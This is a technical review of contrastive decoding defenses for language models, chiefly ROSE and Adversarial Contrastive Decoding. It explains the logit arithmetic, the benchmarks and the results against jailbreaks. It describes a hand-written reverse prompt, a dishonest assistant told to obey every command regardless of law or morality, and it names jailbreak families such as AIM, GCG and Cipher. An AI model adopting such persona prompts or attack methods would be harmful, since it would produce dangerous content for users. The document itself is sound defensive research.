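# Contrastive decoding as a safety defense for language models: ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding

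## How can a harmful prompt make a model's answers safer?

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for generating text with a language model. At each step, a program obtains two sets of scores for the next word, one for the kind of text it should produce and one for the kind it should avoid, and subtracts the second set from the first. ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding use this approach to defend against harmful answers. Both run a single model twice on every request, once under an instruction to be helpful and harmless and once under an instruction to be harmful. The subtraction then lowers the scores of words that the harmful instruction makes more likely.

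Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, wrote the harmful instruction by hand. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, trained both instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of that work as *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*. Neither defense changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Experiments on both defenses mostly used open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models.

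### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function with the name softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between logits matter. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as another, and a gap of 2.3 makes it about ten times as likely.

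The program that runs the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually with a temperature setting T that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are picked more often.

A chat model reads a system prompt, which sets how it should behave, before the user's request. A safe prompt asks for helpful and harmless answers. This usually raises the logits of a refusal when the request is harmful, but not always enough. A model with little safety training may still give "Sure" a higher logit than "Sorry", and rewording the safe prompt may not change that. The defense therefore adds a reverse prompt, a second system prompt meant to elicit the answers that the defense should suppress.

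Contrastive decoding requires access to the model's logits. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes such methods as suited to open-weight models. A company could also apply one to its own closed model, but a customer who sees only the finished text could not.

### The subtraction rule

Both defenses use the same formula:

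$$p_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}(z_{\text{safe}} - \alpha \, z_{\text{reverse}})$$

The contrast weight α sets how strongly the reverse prompt's logits count. At each step, the program runs the model on the safe prompt followed by the request and the answer so far, and keeps the logits for the next token. It does the same with the reverse prompt. It then multiplies the reverse prompt's logits by α, subtracts them from the safe prompt's logits for each candidate token, picks a token from the result, and appends it to both inputs.

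The model under the reverse prompt only scores the next token of the answer that the combined rule is producing; it doesn't generate a harmful answer of its own. Once the shared answer begins with "Sorry", both runs are continuing a refusal, and their scores presumably move closer together. Most of the contrast would then occur in the first few tokens, where the answer turns toward refusing or complying.

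An invented example with three tokens shows the arithmetic. The request is harmful, and α is 0.5, the value both papers used to generate answers.

| Token | Safe logit | Safe probability | Reverse logit | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.0 | 37% | −1.0 | 2.5 | 81% |
| Sure | 2.4 | 55% | 4.0 | 0.4 | 10% |
| The | 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9% |

With the safe prompt alone, greedy decoding picks "Sure", and the answer probably goes on to comply. After the subtraction, it picks "Sorry". The safe prompt put "Sure" ahead by only 0.4, while the reverse prompt put it ahead by 5, so any α above 0.08 would have changed the outcome. The harmful prompt helps because comparing the two runs shows which tokens become likelier when something pushes the model toward harm, which can't be seen from the safe run alone.

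The rule looks a little different in terms of probabilities. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, and subtracting logits means dividing exponentials. The normalizing sums are the same for every token and drop out, which leaves:

$$p_{\text{new}}(i) \propto \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(i)}{p_{\text{reverse}}(i)^{\alpha}}$$

In the example, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.65% under the reverse prompt, and dividing 0.37 by the square root of 0.0065 gives about 4.6. "Sure" has a probability of 96% under the same prompt, which gives about 0.56. The ratio is roughly 8 to 1, as in the last column of the table.

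The division in the formula penalizes every token that the reverse prompt makes likely, whether or not the token is harmful. On a harmless request, those tokens may include the first words of a good answer.

### When both prompts agree

Much of any answer has little to do with safety. The second half of a long word, or the "of" in a stock phrase, should get about the same logits under either prompt. If the logits are exactly the same, the rule gives

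$$z - \alpha z = (1-\alpha)\,z$$

Multiplying the logits by 1 − α keeps the tokens in the same order when α is below 1, so greedy decoding picks the same token. But sampling changes, because the multiplication has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 − α), which is 2 at α = 0.5 and about 3.3 at α = 0.7. If the reverse prompt in the example had given the same logits as the safe prompt, the probability of "The" would have risen from 8% to 18% for no reason related to safety. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and this flattening makes sampling one of them much more likely.

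When α = 1, all the tokens that the two prompts score equally are tied. Above 1, their order reverses, so the least likely of them scores highest. Zhong and colleagues found that performance dropped when they raised α to 1.1 on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and attributed this to disturbed logits on normal tokens. The reversal is a more precise version of that explanation, but they did not test it separately.

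The published experiments largely avoid the flattening because they decode greedily. The pseudocode for ROSE takes the top token at each step, and Zhao and colleagues chose greedy search "for better stability". A chatbot that used α = 0.5 but sampled its answers would be a noticeably different system from the one in the papers.

There is a simple repair, and it was in the literature before either defense. *Guidance* methods write the combination as (1 + γ)·z_safe − γ·z_reverse. Taking out the common factor shows how this relates to the subtraction rule:

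$$(1+\gamma)\,z_{\text{safe}} - \gamma\, z_{\text{reverse}} = (1+\gamma)\left(z_{\text{safe}} - \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\, z_{\text{reverse}}\right)$$

The guidance form is the same rule with α = γ/(1 + γ), except that it then multiplies every logit by 1 + γ. Greedy decoding picks the same token either way. But where the prompts agree, the guidance form returns the original logits, so sampling behaves normally. α also stays below 1 for any positive γ. The example at α = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1, where the guidance form gives "Sorry" about 97% instead of 81%.

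The form comes from image generators. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) brought it to language models, along with the "negative prompt" that describes what to steer away from. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adopted the extra factor so that one setting would control the strength of the contrast and the temperature would control the randomness. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives the same reason for using the factor.

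Papers still use both forms, which makes their reported weights hard to compare. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines contrastive decoding in the guidance form and lists ROSE as an instance, whereas Si and colleagues use the plain subtraction. A weight of 1 in the survey's formula corresponds to a weight of 0.5 in ROSE's.

Even after conversion, a weight that works well in one setting may not work in another. The amount one can safely subtract evidently depends on what is being subtracted. O'Brien and Lewis subtracted a model with 1.5 billion parameters from one with 65 billion and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. The large model alone scored 51.0%. Accuracy rose to 57.7% with γ = 0.25 (α = 0.2) but fell to 44.6% with γ = 1 (α = 0.5).

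### Tokens that neither prompt favors

We can add a fourth token to the example, a fragment of computer code that makes no sense as the start of an answer. Its logit is −3 under the safe prompt and −12 under the reverse prompt. The new logit is −3 + 6 = 3, higher than the 2.5 for "Sorry". The token's probability rises from 0.25% under the safe prompt to 57%, so greedy decoding picks it. The guidance form doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

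*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named the method, describes this problem with subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. In a passage about Hawaii, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. It got the highest contrast score of all because the large model's probability, though tiny, was tens of thousands of times the small model's.

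Their remedy is a plausibility cutoff. Before comparing anything, the program discards every token whose probability under the preferred model is less than a set fraction of the top token's. Li and colleagues set this fraction to one tenth throughout. (They call it α, which is unrelated to the contrast weight here.) In logits, a token survives if it is within 2.3 of the top token. The top token in the example is "Sure" at 2.4, so "The" at 0.5 is kept and the code fragment at −3 is discarded.

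The cutoff also prevents the contrast from overriding obvious choices. The word "unicorn" splits into two tokens, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. The contrast between them is then almost zero, so some bad continuations score higher. The cutoff removes every candidate except the second token, which is then chosen regardless of its score.

The published formulas of ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding have no cutoff. It is hard to say how much this matters at their settings, but the probability form gives a bound. Li and colleagues subtracted at full weight, whereas at α = 0.5 "NetMessage" would score 3 × 10⁻⁹ divided by the square root of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 0.01. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of 0.1 under the large model. It would win with a score of at least 0.1, because dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't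 lower a score. In general, at α = 0.5 a token a thousand times less likely than the leader can overtake it only if the reverse prompt gives that token a probability below one in a million. This should be rare, but with tens of thousands of candidates at every step of a long answer, it may still happen now and then, and one nonsense token can derail the text after it.

The cutoff is easy to add to a prompt-based method. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds it to guidance with a negative prompt and reports that the method performs well in practice. In a safety defense, though, the cutoff can remove the refusal. Suppose a weakly trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 5% under the safe prompt. A cutoff at one tenth of the top token's probability removes every token below 9%, including "Sorry", and no amount of contrast can bring it back. This is most likely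 to happen in the models that most need the defense, so the fraction would probably have to be well under a tenth.

### Where the idea came from

Subtracting logits that favor harmful text began as a way to reduce toxic language. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that human raters had marked as toxic and another on non-toxic comments. It then added the non-toxic model's logits to those of an ordinary GPT-2 and subtracted the toxic model's. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%.

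Liu and colleagues also tried the toxic model alone, and the formula for that version is exactly the guidance form. The chance of a toxic result was then 19%. Text quality fell more: perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 52, compared with 32 for the version with both trained models. They think the contrast between an ordinary model and a toxic one was less effective. ROSE and its successor have a prompt on both sides of the subtraction, which makes them more like the two-model version, though they train no second model.

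Li and colleagues replaced the toxic model with a weak one. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting the predictions of a 125-million-parameter model from those of a 13-billion-parameter model removes some of the habits they share. This takes no extra training, and running the small model adds little computation. However, the method requires a suitable small model with the same vocabulary, and that model is generally weaker rather than especially harmful.

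The remaining step was to get the bad scores from the same model by changing its prompt. O'Brien and Lewis tried this with mathematics, putting wrong worked solutions in front of the problems. Subtracting the resulting scores raised the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% when they subtracted the small model's scores. They noticed that the wrong solutions hadn't hurt the model much, since its accuracy was still 41.3% when it answered with them in its prompt. They suggested that a prompt which disabled the model more thoroughly might work better.

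Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, found evidence for that. They ran a model on each task twice, once with the proper instruction and once with a spoiled one, and subtracted 0.3 times the second set of logits from the first. They used greedy decoding and no cutoff. Some spoiled instructions had missing or random words. Another told the model, "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." Instructions that did more damage to the answers when the model followed them generally brought larger improvements when their logits were subtracted, and the opposite instruction did best overall on the main test. The improvements on that test were modest, at 1.1 to 1.4 points on a score of overlap with reference answers, for four models that started between 41 and 48. Alpaca-7B, which had not been trained on that collection of tasks, improved much more, from 23.6 to 31.4.

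These were ordinary language tasks, such as rewriting questions and tagging keywords, and the aim was to make the model follow instructions more closely. ROSE keeps the subtraction but changes the system prompt instead, and it treats a harmful answer as the opposite of a good one.

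## How well does ROSE work with a hand-written reverse prompt?

Zhong and colleagues gave every model the same safe prompt, the standard system prompt of Llama 2, which instructs the model to give helpful, honest answers without harmful content and not to make things up. They derived three reverse prompts from it. For the first, ChatGPT replaced the text with random words, producing nonsense with much the same sentence structure. For the second, they replaced only the key words with their opposites, so that the prompt calls for unsafe and biased answers. The third is a shorter, more fluent manual rewrite, which describes a dishonest assistant that has to obey every command regardless of law or morality. They also tried the null prompt.

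The manual rewrite usually did best and became the default. It reads a lot like a jailbreak and mostly demands compliance, whereas the opposite-word prompt demands harmful content in every answer. The manual prompt's focus on compliance may partly explain why it works better, since a refusal mainly has to be more likely than the opening words of a compliant answer.

The ROSE paper chose the contrast weight α by testing nine values from −0.5 to 1.1 with Alpaca-7B on the CValues benchmark. (A negative weight adds the reverse prompt's scores instead of subtracting them.) Accuracy rose steadily as α increased to 0.7, so the paper uses 0.7 for multiple-choice questions; it uses 0.5 for written answers. The paper also reports results on CValues, so Alpaca-7B's score there is the best of nine and is probably slightly too high.

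### Models, benchmarks and judge

The experiments covered ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca, each in two sizes, had only been trained to follow instructions. InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat, also in two sizes each, had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The baseline was greedy decoding with the safe prompt.

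Two of the six safety benchmarks are multiple choice. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions and comes in Chinese and English. CValues is Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could use only its 1,712 questions about responsibility, because its safety prompts are not public. The other four require written answers to harmful requests: DangerousQA (200 questions), HarmfulQA (1,960), Do-Not-Answer (939) and the unsafe part of XSTest (200). GPT-3.5 judged those answers.

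SafetyBench is the only benchmark used to test all ten models. In the main experiments, only Alpaca and Vicuna produced written answers, so the largest gains in the paper are for models with little safety training.

### Gains on harmful requests

The table gives the Alpaca results in percent. The scores for DangerousQA and HarmfulQA are harmless rates, and those for XSTest are refusal rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt alone | ROSE |
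|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | Alpaca-7B | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| DangerousQA | Alpaca-13B | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | Alpaca-7B | 66.68 | 36.84 | 75.46 |
| HarmfulQA | Alpaca-13B | 60.31 | 26.38 | 74.29 |
| XSTest (unsafe) | Alpaca-7B | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
| XSTest (unsafe) | Alpaca-13B | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

The largest gain is 13.98 points, for Alpaca-13B on HarmfulQA (Zhong and colleagues give 13.8 in their abstract, apparently a slip). This gain is about 270 more harmless answers out of 1,960, far too many to be chance, though about a quarter of the answers were still harmful. The 7.5-point gain for Alpaca-7B on DangerousQA is only 15 answers out of 200. If the answers with and without ROSE were independent samples, the gain's standard error would be about 4.4 points, so chance could explain some of it.

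The safe prompt improved harmlessness much more than ROSE's subtraction did. Alpaca-7B's harmless rate on DangerousQA was 25.0% without a system prompt and 69.0% with the safe prompt. ROSE raised it another 7.5 points, to 76.5%.

For Vicuna and for Do-Not-Answer, Zhong and colleagues report win rates, with GPT-3.5 choosing whether the baseline or the ROSE answer declined the request more effectively. ROSE won more often than it lost in every pairing. With Alpaca-7B, it also beat two other methods that need no safety training: self-correction, which relies on prompting alone, and ordinary contrastive decoding with a 1.1-billion-parameter model as the weak partner.

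They checked the judge, GPT-3.5, in two ways. GPT-4 gave similar verdicts on both Alpaca models' DangerousQA answers, and human raters' verdicts on Alpaca-7B's answers were close to GPT-3.5's. This is somewhat reassuring, but both checks covered only choices between two answers on DangerousQA, the smallest benchmark. Neither tested the harmless-or-harmful labels used for the HarmfulQA figures.

### Gains on multiple-choice questions

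ROSE improved the SafetyBench scores of all ten models in both languages, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. The gains were generally small, averaging 1.06 points across both languages for the 7B models and 1.10 for the larger ones.

Accuracy fell in some categories even when the average improved. Alpaca-13B's average accuracy in Chinese rose from 63.1% to 64.3%, but its accuracy fell in five of the seven categories. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions on unfairness and bias, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.2%.

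On CValues, ROSE raised the score of Chinese-Alpaca-7B by 3.85 points, Alpaca-7B by 3.68 and Vicuna-7B by 2.93. The two RLHF models gained far less, with InternLM-chat-7B improving by 0.64 points and Qwen-chat-7B by 0.06, or one question out of 1,712. Qwen-chat-7B had less room to improve because it already scored 89.19%.

### Does the reverse prompt have to be harmful?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the gains to the undesired answers that the reverse prompt brings out. If that is right, a prompt without harmful content should help much less. They compared the four prompts on Alpaca-7B, with these changes in accuracy relative to the safe prompt alone:

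| Reverse prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | +2.62 | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Random words | +2.92 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Opposite words | +3.34 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Manual rewrite | +3.69 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The results differ between the two benchmarks. On CValues, the nonsense circus prompt produced 2.92 points of the 3.69-point gain, about four fifths, and even the null prompt produced 2.62. On SafetyBench, random words gained nothing and the null prompt lowered the score substantially. Zhong and colleagues write that all their reverse prompts beat the baseline consistently, which is true on CValues but not on SafetyBench.

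Rearranging the subtraction rule suggests an explanation:

$$z_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{reverse}} = (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{reverse}})$$

At α = 0.7, the difference between the two runs has more than twice the weight of the safe run. If the reverse prompt lacks the safe instructions, even if it is nonsense, the difference includes the effect of those instructions, and the rule amplifies it. This is useful when the safe instructions help, as they did on CValues, where they raised Alpaca-7B from 65.77% with no system prompt to 68.80%.

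On the English SafetyBench they barely mattered. Accuracy was 59.9% without them and 60.2% with them. The difference between the runs must therefore come mostly from something else, perhaps the effect of putting a long paragraph before the question, and amplifying that would lower accuracy. Random words keep the paragraph's length and shape, which might be why they lowered accuracy less than the null prompt did. This explanation fits all four rows, but nobody has tested it.

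Zhong and colleagues also found that, on CValues, ROSE gained more from subtracting reverse prompts that lowered accuracy further when used alone. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for spoiled instructions. However, it can't separate the two explanations, because a reverse prompt lowers safety both by asking for harm and by replacing the safe prompt.

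On DangerousQA, the second effect seems to account for nearly all of ROSE's gain. Alpaca-7B scored 24.0% under the manual reverse prompt and 25.0% under no prompt, so the harmful wording lowered the score by only one point. The wording may still have changed the logits in ways this score doesn't capture. The published comparison, which subtracts the null prompt and random words, covers only multiple choice. The obvious experiment would be to repeat it on written answers, where ROSE's gains are largest. Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison for their trained prompts, and the results suggest that the harmful content helps.

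The exact wording mattered little, at least on CValues. ChatGPT rewrote the manual prompt in eight ways, and with Vicuna-7B all eight beat the baseline by similar amounts. This is a weak test of robustness if nonsense gets most of the gain on the same benchmark. (The paper also has two different baselines for Vicuna-7B on CValues. The main comparison has 64.89%, while an analysis of system prompts has 80.37%, which is exactly Chinese-Alpaca-7B's score and probably a copying error.)

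### ROSE and safety training

Zhong and colleagues also compared ROSE with training-based methods, again on CValues. Safety-LLaMA-7B, an Alpaca-style model with additional training on safety examples, scored 72.55% with ordinary decoding. Alpaca-7B with ROSE scored 72.49%, a difference of one question. ROSE also helped models that already had safety training. Safety-LLaMA-7B improved to 74.53%, and Llama-2-chat-7B, an RLHF model, improved from 75.82% to 79.56%. Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training, gained the most, from 56.48% to 63.03%.

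The CValues results don't show that ROSE can replace safety training, because CValues, as used here, tests whether a model picks the more responsible option from a list. A model can do this well and still explain how to build a weapon when asked. There is no comparison of ROSE with safety training on harmless rates.

The gains on RLHF models are also uneven, from 3.74 points for Llama-2-chat-7B to almost nothing for Qwen-chat-7B. One likely reason is that a hand-written prompt doesn't corrupt a well-trained model much. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, put unsafe instructions into the system prompt of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model still refused 63.3% of harmful requests, down from 91.4%. When the reverse run also refuses, its logits are similar to the safe run's, so subtracting them has little effect.

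### Jailbreaks

In the ROSE paper, Zhong and colleagues test only one jailbreak, a widely used prompt that they put before every question in DangerousQA and Do-Not-Answer. They ran the test on Safety-LLaMA and Llama-2-chat, and GPT-3.5 preferred the ROSE answers to the baseline answers. But they report only win rates, and an answer can win by being the less harmful of two harmful ones or the more polite of two refusals, so we can't tell how many attacks ROSE stopped.

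In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested ROSE on newer models as a baseline for their own defense. They ran seven kinds of jailbreak with greedy decoding and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks blocked without a defense and with ROSE.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (an amoral persona) | 57 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 6 → 7 |
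| AutoDAN (readable prompts found by search) | 30 → 83 | 47 → 52 | 31 → 50 |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 0 → 51 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 25 |
| GCG (optimized strings of tokens) | 60 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 90 → 100 |
| Jailbroken (a mixed set) | 61 → 85 | 46 → 58 | 57 → 67 |
| Multilingual (requests in other languages) | 22 → 61 | 14 → 12 | 1 → 20 |
| ReNeLLM (requests nested in a scenario) | 37 → 85 | 3 → 0 | 27 → 87 |
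| Average | 38.1 → 79.9 | 41.4 → 45.0 | 30.3 → 50.9 |

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, print the same figures for ROSE, so the two papers count as one measurement. (The 22 for Llama on multilingual attacks comes from their version. The earlier paper has 67, which doesn't fit its own average.)

ROSE doubled the share of blocked attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it on Qwen2.5-7B, where three of the seven attacks succeeded slightly more often than without it. It is unclear how many of the blocked attacks ended in a proper refusal, since a garbled answer also counts as a block. In the same experiments, ROSE's answers to ordinary requests were almost always judged worse than the undefended model's.

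### PromptCD

In *PromptCD*, a more recent method, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) get larger improvements from much the same idea. They wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each behavior they wanted to strengthen, including harmlessness, and subtracted the negative prompt's log-probabilities with a weight of 0.5. With greedy decoding, this would rank tokens as ROSE's rule does, except that they added the plausibility cutoff of Li and colleagues.

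They tested harmlessness on SafeEdit, a set of 1,350 harmful questions wrapped in attack prompts. A trained classifier labeled the answers safe or unsafe. These are the percentages of safe answers, first with the attack prompt and then with the harmful question alone:

| Model | Attack, undefended | Attack, PromptCD | Question alone, undefended | Question alone, PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40.59 | 96.67 | 76.96 | 98.67 |
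| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.15 | 95.26 | 54.81 | 92.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 9.85 | 38.67 | 34.44 | 86.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 76.00 | 72.59 | 88.89 |

On three of the four models, PromptCD also beat DINM, a method that edits the weights of the layers it identifies as toxic. The exception was Llama-3, where DINM reached 99.26% but the model's fluency score fell from 7.46 to 1.50. With PromptCD, the fluency score was 5.95.

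These gains are not comparable with ROSE's because the baselines differ. Zhong and colleagues started from a model that already had the safe prompt, whereas Bi and colleagues started from the original model and have no result for the positive prompt alone. Bi and colleagues did test different subtraction weights on Llama-2. Across four variations of the attacks, the average safe rate was about 41% for the undefended model, 83.29% at a weight of 0.2, 89.98% at 0.5 and 85.34% at 0.8. Most of the improvement came with very little subtraction, which is what one would expect if the positive prompt accounted for most of it, as the safe prompt did for Alpaca-7B.

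The Qwen2.5-7B result is still surprising compared with the 3.6 points ROSE gained on the same model. The attacks, prompts and judges all differed, so the gap has many possible causes. Mistral's weak result under attack might come from the cutoff removing refusals, but Bi and colleagues did not look into this.

Bi and colleagues tested PromptCD without the cutoff, but on a different task. The models answered factual questions for which the supplied text contradicted what they had learned in training, and the score was how often the output contained either of the two expected answers. Llama-2-7B scored 78.9% with ordinary decoding, 77.8% with PromptCD, and only 30.7% with PromptCD minus the cutoff. The other three models lost between 27 and 42 points without the cutoff. So even at a weight of 0.5, omitting the cutoff can do a lot of damage over a whole answer. ROSE's prompts are different,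 so its lack of a cutoff may matter less, but the result is still a good reason to read some of the answers before trusting a harmless rate.

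## What does Adversarial Contrastive Decoding gain by training its prompts?

A hand-written reverse prompt depends on its author's guess about which words will bring out harmful answers from a particular model. Zhao and colleagues replaced the guess with a short training procedure, Opposite Prompt Optimization, which produces two soft prompts called the Safeguarding Prompt and the Adversarial Prompt. A soft prompt is a sequence of embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. Training can adjust each number freely, so a soft prompt isn't limited to the vectors of real tokens, as a written prompt is.

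### Opposite Prompt Optimization

ChatGPT first wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, using a method from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B, trained to follow instructions without any safety examples, then answered each instruction once under a written safe prompt, once under a written reverse prompt and once under the null prompt, giving 600 instruction-answer pairs. ChatGPT labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Zhao and colleagues used the uncensored model because its answers to unsafe instructions included a fair number of both.

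The Safeguarding Prompt starts as the embeddings of the written safe prompt, and the Adversarial Prompt starts as those of the written reverse prompt. Training changes only these embeddings, while the model's weights stay fixed. For the Safeguarding Prompt, it minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}[\log p_t] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{complied}}[\log(1-p_t)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\log p_t]$$

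Here p_t is the probability that the model gives to the next token of a stored answer when the soft prompt stands before the instruction. Each term is an average over one group of answers:

- The "refused" term covers refusals of unsafe instructions. It is the usual likelihood loss and gets smaller as the model finds these refusals more likely.
- The "complied" term covers compliant answers to unsafe instructions. It is an unlikelihood loss, which grows when the model finds an unwanted token likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01.
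- The "safe" term covers answers to safe instructions. It rewards the model for still giving them, so that the prompt doesn't teach it to refuse everything.

The loss for the Adversarial Prompt swaps the roles of refusal and compliance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{complied}}[\log p_t] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}[\log(1-p_t)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\log p_t]$$

Both losses contain the same "safe" term, which pushes the model toward the same answers to harmless requests under either prompt. The subtraction should therefore change little on those requests under greedy decoding. A hand-written reverse prompt has no such training to keep it from changing harmless answers.

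Training took about 190 updates (five passes over 600 pairs in batches of 16) and less than three minutes per model on one A100, a data-center graphics processor. Each model needs its own pair of prompts, but the stored answers used to train them can come from a different model. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts for two uncensored Llama models on answers from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Guanaco, and the harmless rate was at least 90% in every case. They infer that the prompts capture a general tendency to refuse or comply rather than the wording of particular answers.

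### Results on seven models

The main test covered seven models and five benchmarks of harmful requests (AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test), with 100 requests from each. Decoding was greedy with α = 0.5, and ChatGPT judged the answers. The two untrained comparisons follow Instructive Decoding: both use the written safe prompt and subtract either the null prompt or the written reverse prompt. These are the harmless rates in percent, averaged over the benchmarks:

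| Model | Safe prompt only | Null prompt subtracted | Written reverse prompt subtracted | Both prompts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
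| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

Training the prompts added 7 of the 21 points that the full method gained over the safe prompt. The other 14 came from subtracting the null prompt, which requires no training and no harmful prompt.

Chance probably can't explain the benefit of training. Five of the seven models gained more than 5 points over the better of the two untrained versions. The other two, Vicuna and Mistral, were already above 95% with either untrained version and hardly changed. A single benchmark score is based on 100 requests, so its 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way for a score near 93% and about 10 points for a score near 50%. The model averages are based on 500 requests, so their margins are less than half as wide.

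(Two printed numbers are apparently typing errors. The average for the written reverse prompt on Malicious Instruct appears as 0.894, but its seven scores average 0.849. Bloom's AdvBench score with the safe prompt appears as 0.29, but the printed averages require 0.49. Neither affects the averages above.)

### Null prompt or harmful prompt?

The written reverse prompt did no better than the null prompt here. The one-point difference is well within the noise, and the null prompt did better on four of the seven models. In ROSE's ablation, however, the manual reverse prompt beat the null prompt on both multiple-choice benchmarks.

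The type of test may explain the disagreement. Subtracting the null prompt amplifies the safe prompt's effect. That effect was slight on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions but can be large when a model has to write an answer to a harmful request.

Zhao and colleagues also worded their reverse prompt differently, mostly replacing key words with their opposites and adding an order to follow every instruction. In the ROSE paper, Zhong and colleagues found that an opposite-word prompt did slightly worse than their manual rewrite. The manual rewrite might therefore have beaten the null prompt on written answers too, but neither paper includes that comparison.

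### Which of the two trained prompts matters?

Zhao and colleagues also paired trained prompts with written ones on the two uncensored Llama models, using AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA. The table includes the matching scores from the main test, so it covers every combination. Scores are averages over the three benchmarks, in percent. The columns show which prompt was used on the safe side of the subtraction.

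| Subtracted prompt | Llama-2, written safe prompt | Llama-2, Safeguarding Prompt | Llama-3, written safe prompt | Llama-3, Safeguarding Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null prompt | 87.7 | 79.3 | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| Written reverse prompt | 82.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 97.7 |
| Adversarial Prompt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 99.3 |

Training only the harmful prompt, called the Adversarial Prompt, gained nothing over using the null prompt. Paired with the written safe prompt, the Adversarial Prompt scored 4 points below the null prompt on Llama-2 and about the same on Llama-3.

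On Llama-3, most of the benefit of training comes from the Safeguarding Prompt. Contrasting it with the null prompt gave 97.3% harmless answers, and replacing the null prompt with the Adversarial Prompt added only six more out of 300. On Llama-2, the same replacement added 46. The Llama-2 result is the best evidence in either paper that harmful content in the reverse prompt helps, but it comes from one model and appears only when the safe prompt is also trained.

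On Llama-2, with the null prompt subtracted, the Safeguarding Prompt unexpectedly did worse than the written prompt it started from, mostly because it scored 68% on HarmfulQA, while the written prompt scored 91%. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this result. It may mean that a soft prompt trained to work by itself isn't necessarily a good one to amplify.

### Why subtracting harm isn't enough

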